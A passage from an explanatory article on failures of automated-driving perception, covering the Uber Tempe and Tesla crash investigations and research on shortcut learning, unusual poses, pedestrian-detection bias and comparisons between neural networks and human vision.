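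A tenth of a second later, the software changed the label to "other", placed the object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. That plan would have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg kept walking to the right. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that it could no longer steer past her and treated the situation as an emergency for the first time.

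### The delay before braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing or reducing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, a rate known as jerk. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

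If the hazard remained afterwards, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent a collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The alert sounded, and the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed from 44 to 39 mph, largely because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

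Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Detectors involve the same trade-off between missing real objects and detecting ones that aren't there, but Uber made that trade-off when deciding how soon the car should brake. The system had detected a real object and correctly predicted a collision, but the delay still postponed its response.

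Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at roughly 8.4 m/s², which is above the software's limit of 7 m/s² but slightly below the 9 m/s² that police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Braking at the software's limit from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph, if the brakes had reached that force instantly. But under the jerk limit, braking took 1.4 seconds to build to that level, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Without the delay, and with nothing else changed, the collision would probably have happened at 30 to 35 mph.

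The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched these off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said that Uber's radars and the Volvo's used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize one command over another if the two systems conflicted.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It didn't have to stop to avoid her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had a stake in the result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, obtained similar results on a closed course, where a real XC90 either avoided a moving dummy pushing a bicycle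 or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### The person behind the wheel

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In-car video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but its data show no interaction at that time.

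The NTSB estimated from tests of sight distance and braking that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

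In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green accepts the NTSB's account of how repeated uneventful trips make a driver less vigilant, but he objects that the agency named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. His objection has merit, because the NTSB itself wrote that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times.

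The operator still chose to stream a television show, and Uber's rules prohibited phone use. But Uber knew that operators broke this rule, because it had caught 18 of them on video over about ten months, although supervisors rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

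Outside supervision was even weaker. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the Arizona authorities had collected no information from developers to monitor the safety of their testing. Uber's record might not have alerted them anyway, because another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode.

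### How much of the crash was a perception failure?

The perception system detected Herzberg early and kept detecting her, but it gave her the wrong labels and repeatedly lost her tracking history. In detector terms, this was a misclassification combined with a lost track, not a missed detection. The misclassification need not have been fatal, because a car can avoid something crossing its lane without knowing whether it is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a shopping trolley.

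The more serious fault was how much the rest of the software depended on the label. If the network had consistently labeled her a pedestrian, the software could have predicted from her movement that she would cross. It might also have predicted this if it had kept her earlier positions whatever the label, and given them more weight than the assumption that bicycles follow lanes. Uber's engineers had chosen these rules, so training the network better would not have changed them. A better classifier would have made the flaw less likely to matter, but an unfamiliar object could still have triggered it.

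After that, a crash could happen only if several backups failed together. Uber had restricted its own emergency braking and disabled Volvo's, so it relied on one operator's attention. The NTSB similarly expected a system under development to make mistakes, and concluded that the danger depended on the safeguards around it. It also noted that people crossing outside crosswalks were a foreseeable hazard. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operator training included jaywalkers.

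### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

- The system keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes.
- It can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer waits before emergency braking, and it brakes hard even if it can only reduce the severity of a crash.
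- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, so braking can reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second instead of 1.4 seconds.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stay on, because Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency.

Uber also put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department.

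When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the system labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. Uber ran this test itself, on a scene its engineers had every reason to study closely. The new version also included other changes, so the result does not show how much any single fix contributed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but that finding applies only to speeds up to 25 mph.

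### Williston: a truck that the system never registered

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car drove under the trailer at 74 mph, and its driver died. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which combines cruise control with lane keeping.

NTSB investigators found that Tesla had designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not identify, but only if the radar detected it too. The car's data contain no sign that it detected the truck as a vehicle or as anything else, and the car gave no warning and did not brake.

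This limitation was common at the time. The regulator NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their systems, and none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, neither the Tesla nor a comparable car from another maker responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA concluded that the Tesla system had no defect because it had worked as designed.

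The evidence can neither confirm nor rule out the popular explanation that the camera could not distinguish the trailer's pale side from a bright sky. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but none showed the crash. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. That makes glare an unlikely cause, but a pale object against a pale background can have low contrast even without it. The car's data was also much less detailed than the object-by-object history from Tempe, and the NTSB had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to read it.

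The agency named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. Autopilot tracked the car driver's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel. It was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds.

### Delray Beach: two sensors that never agreed

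On 1 March 2019, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, also in Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed the path of a Tesla Model 3, which hit the trailer at 69 mph with Autopilot on. The Tesla's driver, who had switched on automatic steering only 9.9 seconds before the crash, also died.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) adds a detail that was missing in the Williston case. Tesla told investigators that the camera software failed to reliably detect and follow the truck as it crossed. The camera and radar data never matched, and the car could not begin emergency braking without a match. Tesla also said that its warning and braking systems were not designed for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed.

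Requiring two sensors to agree reduces phantom braking but increases misses. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of hazards and each report an obstacle on 5% of empty stretches of road, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both report something, it brakes on 0.25% of empty stretches but misses 19% of hazards. These figures are invented, and real sensors often fail together. A second sensor reduces misses only if the system sometimes acts on one sensor's evidence.

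The truck began to cross at most about four seconds before the impact. At 69 mph, the car would cover 123 metres in four seconds, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 68 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at that speed it would have given a warning only after about 25 seconds.

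The car's forward camera recorded the truck crossing its path. Investigators could easily see the truck in the video, but the video doesn't show which step in the software failed. Tesla's explanation omits the label that the software assigned when it did detect the truck, how long each detection lasted, and what the radar reported. The crash happened in poor light shortly before dawn, but the NTSB did not identify the light as the reason for the failure.

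### Mountain View and the limits on where Autopilot works

Another fatal Tesla crash happened in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg's death. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that the car hit a crash attenuator, a crushable barrier in front of a fixed obstacle. Collision warning and emergency braking systems of that period were designed and tested for vehicles travelling along the same path, not for fixed roadside barriers or crossing trucks.

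During that investigation, Tesla argued that formal limits on where a system may operate do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. The NTSB disagreed. Tesla's own manual described Autopilot as a system for limited-access highways without cross traffic, yet drivers could turn it on wherever the lane markings were clear enough. The roads in Williston and Delray Beach both had cross traffic. After Williston, the agency had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. By January 2020, only Tesla had not officially responded.

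## 2017 to 2021: errors caused by odd angles, unexpected objects and misleading backgrounds

Investigators could list every label that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but they could not explain why the network produced them. Researchers can study such questions more directly with publicly available networks, because they can change a picture and run the network again. Between 2017 and 2021 they found many pictures that networks get wrong without any disturbance calculated to fool them, such as a cow on a beach or a bus on its side. Most of these experiments tested classifiers, not the object detectors that cars rely on. In experiments that tested both, the detectors performed somewhat better.

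### Sheep in empty fields

Microsoft's Azure image-labelling service tagged sheep in photographs of empty green hillsides. Janelle Shane, who reported this on the blog AI Weirdness (2018), saw it happen with every landscape of that type. The service also mislabelled real animals in unusual places. It labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leads as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes. Shane was collecting funny mistakes and did not measure how common they were. The errors probably occurred because many training photographs labelled "sheep" show grassy hillsides, so the network learned to treat a grassy hillside as evidence of sheep.

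In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule of this kind a shortcut. It works on test pictures that resemble the training pictures and fails when conditions change. They demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but because it had learned to use position, its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer depended on shape. Position and shape both gave the right label for every training picture, so nothing in the training data favoured shape, the rule people had in mind.

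Shortcuts can be hard to notice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

### Why training rewards a shortcut

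Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures with a cow and 1,000 without. Grass appears in 95% of the cow pictures and 5% of the others. A network that ignores the animal and answers "cow" whenever it detects grass gets these results:

- Cows on grass: 950 right
- Cows elsewhere: 50 wrong
- No cow and no grass: 950 right
- No cow but grass: 50 wrong

It scores 95% and will score the same on any test set collected the same way, but it scores zero on 100 pictures of cows on a beach.

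Real networks combine several clues, but the background can still outweigh the animal. Suppose the network also detects cow shapes, and is right about them 90% of the time. Grass is 19 times as common in pictures with cows as in pictures without them (95% against 5%), and a detected cow shape is 9 times as common (90% against 10%). Half the pictures contain a cow, so the odds start at 1 to 1. If the two clues are otherwise unrelated, detecting a cow shape multiplies the odds of a cow by 9, while the absence of grass divides them by 19.

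| Picture | Odds of a cow | Confidence in "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | 9 / 19 = 0.47 | 32% |
| Empty green field | 19 / 9 = 2.1 | 68% |

The network misses the cow on the beach and reports one in the empty field, although it weighs shape and grass exactly as the training data justify. If it were right about shapes 99% of the time, its confidence that a cow was present would be 84% for the beach and 16% for the field, and both errors would disappear. Training pushes the network only weakly towards recognising shapes better, because only 100 of the 2,000 pictures penalise it for relying on the grass, and a large network may memorise those.

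More pictures of the same kind don't solve the problem, because 95% of the cows in them would also stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large collections in general still contain many such regularities. A network can also use texture as a shortcut, as when it is shown a cat with an elephant's skin and labels it an elephant.

Researchers still find errors like the imaginary sheep in newer systems. *DASH* (2025) is a method for finding objects that vision-language models systematically report in pictures that do not contain them. The object detector used in its automatic checks missed some clearly visible pots and taps, and it did not seem to count vans or trucks as cars.

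### The same animals in front of a new camera

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a test of the commercial service Clarifai on three photographs of cows. Clarifai labelled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a photograph taken on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. It labelled another seaside photograph "mammal" but not "cow".

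Three photographs are weak evidence, so the researchers turned to camera traps, which biologists leave in one place to photograph passing animals automatically. Each camera's background barely changes, and no photographer chooses the composition. The researchers used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained networks on about 13,500 images from ten sites, then tested them on images taken on other days at those sites and on images from nine new sites. The classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network used in several studies of this period.

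| Test | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole picture: share wrong | 19% | 41% |
| Classifier, picture cropped to the animal: share wrong | 8% | 20% |
| Object detector: average precision | 77% | 71% |

Average precision combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, and higher is better. Cropping removed most of the background and more than halved the classifier's errors, but the error rate still more than doubled at new sites. Background was therefore only part of the problem, because lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, and cropping does not remove those differences.

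The detector lost only about six points. The camera traps take up to five pictures in a row, and when the researchers used the detector's most confident result from each sequence, it scored about 85% at both familiar and new sites. A car's cameras also photograph the same object many times, so this result is more relevant to driving than the classifier's 41%. Using several pictures would not help with an object the network misses in every one.

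Adding more pictures from the same ten sites helped little. The classifier got 80.6% right at new sites when trained on a quarter of the cropped images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap between familiar and new sites to narrow with far more than ten.

Conservation researchers have since adapted to the problem. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, propose finding animals everywhere with one general detector and naming them with a separate classifier trained on a smaller set of local pictures. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) describes four annual contests whose organisers kept all pictures from the test cameras out of the training set, so that entrants could not benefit from familiar backgrounds.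 *WildIng* (2026) tests models on the original photographs and on pictures from the African savanna to study how well recognition carries over between regions.

### Confident labels from a tenth of the picture

A different way to find out what a classifier relies on is to remove parts of a picture until the label fails. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did this in three steps:

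1. They took a photograph that the network labelled with high confidence.
2. They blanked out the pixels that seemed to matter least to that confidence.
3. They repeated this until they had a small set of pixels that still gave the same label with at least 90% confidence.

For Inception-v3 on ImageNet photographs, the remaining pixels made up an average of 9% of each picture. Many lay along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In a photograph of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in photographs of a traffic light and a street sign they were in the sky.

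The researchers call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to a person. To check whether these pixels really predict the label or the network was just overconfident, they ran a further test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They kept the most useful 5% of each picture, about 51 pixels out of 1,024. One network correctly labelled 92.5% of the full pictures and 92.5% of these fragments, while people correctly labelled only 19% of the fragments. A new network trained only on fragments also reached 92.5%, compared with 50% when the pixels were chosen at random.

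Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real patterns that run through the whole collection, much like the faint but predictive patterns that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had found in adversarial examples. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the original network chose the pixels after processing the entire picture, for both test and training images, so the choice may itself carry information about the label. Other networks trained on full pictures classified only 26 to 29% of one network's fragments correctly. A network that can recognise a traffic light from the sky alone may also still use the traffic light itself when both are visible.

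One partial remedy was to blank out a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing, which prevents a network from depending on just a few pixels. For one network, this raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures from 69% to 75%, but lowered it on clean ones from 92.5% to 91%.

### Ordinary photographs that fool classifiers

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test made up of 7,500 unaltered photographs of 200 kinds of object. The researchers left out easily confused labels so that any mistake would be serious, such as labelling a Persian cat a candle.

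The researchers searched for pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, mislabels. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users post and identify wildlife. They deleted every picture that ResNet-50 labelled correctly or for which it gave the right answer more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. Limiting how many pictures could show the same mistake reduced these to 1,452, from which they picked 80 clear ones by hand.

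A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of the collection right, compared with about 90% or more for ordinary classifiers on standard photographs of the same 200 kinds of object. The low score is largely a result of the selection, because the researchers had kept only pictures on which this type of network fails. It doesn't mean that classifiers fail on 98% of real photographs, and even among the dragonflies, 89% did not survive the first filter. The more informative finding is that networks with other designs failed on the same pictures:

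| Network or training method | Correct on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with about ten times the training data | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a newer design without convolutions | 28.2% |

The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Adversarial training, the best-established defence against calculated disturbances, did not help on ImageNet-A. Better network designs helped more than extra labelled data. Accuracy has since risen quickly, and in 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, got 77% right. ImageNet-A therefore shows a common weakness of classifiers from the late 2010s, not a fixed limit of neural networks.

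Many of the errors look like shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and rubbish containers with garbage trucks. Other errors are harder to explain. Networks labelled photographs of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, and the label changed erratically from one frame to the next. In Uber's software, label changes like these would have erased an object's movement history.

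*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) applies a similar selection method to object detectors, with human annotators checking the pictures.

### Vehicles at unusual angles

People mostly photograph vehicles upright and from a few familiar directions. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well neural networks recognise objects from other directions. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, and rendered each one against plain grey. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the renderings that showed common views, slightly better than its 77% on real ImageNet photographs, so unrealistic rendering cannot explain most of its errors from unusual angles.

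The researchers then placed each object at random positions and distances and rotated it randomly in all three dimensions. The network classified the typical object correctly in 3.09% of cases. The widely repeated figure that networks misclassify 97% of poses comes from this result. The 97% figure is not an error rate for roads, where nearly all vehicles are upright. Many of the random positions were also far from the camera, and most of the correct answers came from nearby objects.

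Small changes from a familiar view are more relevant to driving. The researchers started with poses that the network labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. Typically, tipping the object forwards or backwards by 8 degrees, turning it by 10 degrees or moving it sideways by two pixels was enough to make the network mislabel it. A vehicle on a steep ramp can tilt by 8 degrees. The network's confidence was usually lower for wrong labels (typically 21%) than for correct ones (41%), so a confidence threshold would have caught many of the errors. But across the 30 objects, the network still gave 797 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence.

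Alcorn and colleagues tested whether other networks made the same errors, using poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. The classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 got more than 99% of them wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector, got 75.5% wrong for the 13 objects in categories it was trained to detect. Its failure rate on random poses may be lower, because these were chosen from poses that Inception-v3 had already mislabelled.

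Training on unusual poses helped AlexNet recognize the objects used in training, but did little for others of the same kind. After the network had trained on odd views of the 30 models, its error rate on new poses of those models fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven other models from the same categories, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The researchers thought that training on many more models might help, as might a network that represents objects in three dimensions. Unlike a classifier that works from single pictures, a car with lidar gets some three-dimensional information directly.

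Alcorn and colleagues mention the truck in the 2016 Williston crash as a possible example of an unusual view, but the car's data can't confirm this.

### An elephant in the living room

Object detectors also make mistakes when a familiar object appears in an unusual scene, and the object can affect how they label other things around it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph into different positions in a photograph of a living room and ran a leading detector on each version. The detector had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with objects labelled in 80 categories, including elephants, chairs and cups. It missed the elephant in several positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some versions, it also missed a cup or a book that it had previously found, or changed a chair's label to couch.

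The researchers then pasted an object into many different positions in 29 images and measured how it affected detection of the other objects. They compared the detector's boxes before and after, and counted a position as disruptive if boxes with the same label overlapped by less than half on average, with missing boxes counted as zero. They found that 20.6% of positions were disruptive, often because the pasted object covered something else. Among positions where it covered nothing, 4.5% were still disruptive. Under the strictest test, which required an overlap of 99%, that figure rose to 22.4%.

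An object can affect distant boxes because a detector's information about one box comes partly from outside it. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this with a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled a zebra:

- Blanking everything outside the cat's box left the label at "zebra".
- Blanking everything except the cat itself changed it to "cat".
- Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

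The clean-up step that deletes overlapping boxes may spread the effect further. If the elephant hides one object, the detector may no longer delete a second box that overlapped it, and that box can then affect its neighbours.

Pasting also leaves unnaturally sharp edges, which are rare in training images and may account for some of the errors. The researchers saw similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so the combination of objects can't be the whole cause. In one such picture, the detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control.

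A more recent experiment on street scenes also found that position matters. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a written prompt describes. The researchers used an image generator to place a robot at random points on a road and prompted the detector to find an "object on the street". The detector repeatedly missed the robot in certain areas of the picture. Across several models, an object's location affected detection more than what the object was. The experiment differs from the elephant test, but it shows that newer detectors can also miss an object in one place and find it in another.

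### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Uneven training data can also make a detector less reliable for some people than for others. Martim Brandão's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared published results from 33 detection methods on urban photographs of people. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults, on average about 1.4 times as often. The evidence was thin, because only about 40 of the 589 people were children, one person assigned all the labels, and only two of the methods were deep neural networks.

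A larger study confirmed the difference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight neural-network detectors on 8,311 images taken from vehicles. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and counted a person as missed if no box overlapped theirs by more than half. These are the average shares of people missed:

| Groups compared | Conditions | Missed in each group |
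|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | All images | 43.9% and 23.8% |
| Children and adults | Day | 41.3% and 18.8% |
| Children and adults | Night | 63.2% and 37.7% |
| Women and men | Day | 17.3% and 17.2% |
| Women and men | Night | 36.6% and 33.2% |
| Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people | All images | 29.7% and 30.2% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because children fill fewer pixels, and detectors miss small objects more often. They did not compare children with adults who appear equally small, so unfamiliarity with children may also be a cause. Only 591 of the roughly 20,000 people in the test images were children, and training datasets may be just as unbalanced. If size is the whole cause, a detector will find the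 child once the car is closer, but if children are unfamiliar to the network, it may need more training pictures of them.

The evidence on skin tone is more disputed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well eight detectors found people with lighter and darker skin in American driving images. When a predicted box had to overlap the real one by at least 75% to count as correct, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the usual threshold of 50%, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. Most of the gap therefore came from boxes that were in roughly the right place but did not fit tightly, rather than from people the detectors missed.

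The test images included only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score for the smaller group could be off by as much as 17 points. All eight detectors showed a gap in the same direction at the stricter threshold, but their results are not independent because they were all tested on the same people. One detector did better on darker-skinned people in the night images, but those images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

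Li and colleagues later applied the 50% threshold to 3,513 people from the same collection who had skin-tone labels, and found no significant difference on average. Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. These findings agree with the earlier result at that threshold. Li and colleagues did not test whether boxes fit less tightly around darker-skinned people, which could still matter when a car has to judge precisely where someone is standing.

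None of these studies tested a car's complete perception system. Brandão points out that a car's cameras capture each pedestrian in many frames as it approaches, which gives it more chances to detect a child. He also notes that most automated cars use lidar as well. Lidar might not remove the difference, because the recordings used to train a lidar detector can also contain too few children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) extends the comparison to people's posture and how much of their body is hidden, both of which can vary widely when a child runs out between parked cars.

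## 2018 to 2026: experiments comparing networks with human vision

Most of the experiments with odd angles and misleading backgrounds tested only networks, and the researchers assumed or estimated how well people would do. A network that misses a cow on a beach seems to recognise things very differently from a person, and a proper comparison tests this by giving both the same pictures and the same list of possible answers. Robert Geirhos and other researchers in Tübingen, Germany, have run many such experiments since 2018.

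### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture suggest different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One picture has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with 71% confidence and the repainted version an Indian elephant with 64%.

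The full test had 1,280 such pictures, drawn from 16 everyday categories including bear, bottle, car and truck. People saw each picture for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the team's papers give both figures), followed by a patch of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then discarded every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. The shape score was the share of the remaining answers that matched the shape.

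| Observer | Share of shape choices |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Much of this difference comes from the training pictures. The team also tested a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about how they fit together. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. If fur alone usually identifies an animal, a network can do well in training without learning outlines, just as it can label cows by the grass around them.

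The researchers then repainted the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 of the same design, trained on these pictures, chose shape 81% of the time. Using a version trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures as the basis for an object detector raised the detector's average precision on a standard test from 70.7% to 75.1%, probably because a detector has to draw boxes whose edges line up with the outlines of objects.

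### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can each get 90% of pictures right and fail on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency, which compares how often two observers agree with how often they would agree by chance. Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare people's ratings:

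kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each get 90 of 100 pictures right, and they agree on 86 of them.

- Expected agreement: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- Observed agreement: 0.86
- Kappa: (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22

Each observer makes ten errors. They share three, whereas by chance they would share one. If they shared all ten, kappa would be 1.

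On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. Between a person and ResNet-50 it was 0.068, and between a person and AlexNet, a much older network, it was slightly higher at 0.080. Networks agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Two networks trained on the same pictures may well fail together, so a second network may not catch the first one's mistakes.

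The low kappa between people and ResNet-50 is largely due to the gap in their accuracy. Kappa can reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate. In this test only the shape counted as correct, so people were right about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 about 18%. People therefore had to be right where the network was wrong on at least 60% of the pictures, which limited kappa to about 0.12. The low score mostly repeats the finding that ResNet-50 followed texture, and is weaker evidence about which pictures were hard for the network.

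The same problem affects the most direct evidence that a preference for shape leads to more human-like errors. When Geirhos and colleagues compared versions of a network trained on different amounts of repainted pictures, kappa with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195 as the shape score rose from 20.5% to 81.4%. Some of that increase probably came from the network getting more answers right, which raises the maximum possible kappa. Even the best version stayed well below 0.331, the kappa between people.

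### Larger models

By 2021 the difference in accuracy between networks and people had largely disappeared. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers in total. The pictures came in 17 altered forms, including sketches, silhouettes, and pictures that had been rotated or had noise added. The best networks matched or beat people on most of these forms, and the biggest improvement came from training on far more pictures, in one case 940 million.

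More accurate networks also made errors more like those of humans on five of the 17 forms, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve, which included noise, low contrast and rotation. The more strongly the team's networks had been adversarially trained, the more they classified images by shape, but the worse they handled random distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

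*LAION-C* (2025) repeated the comparison with new distortions that were probably absent from the networks' training data. The best networks again matched or slightly outperformed people, but most networks did worse than people on pictures broken into mosaics or disturbed by digital glitches.

Shape scores also rose. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their network, ViT-22B, matched human shape preferences better than any earlier network. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) then reported even higher scores for programs built to generate pictures. Researchers can use such a program as a classifier by testing which label best helps it to reconstruct a picture. Google's Imagen labelled pictures by shape 99% of the time, more often than people did.

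*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares these models on the 17 altered forms. The table includes OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP.

| Observer | Shape score | Kappa with people | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
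| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

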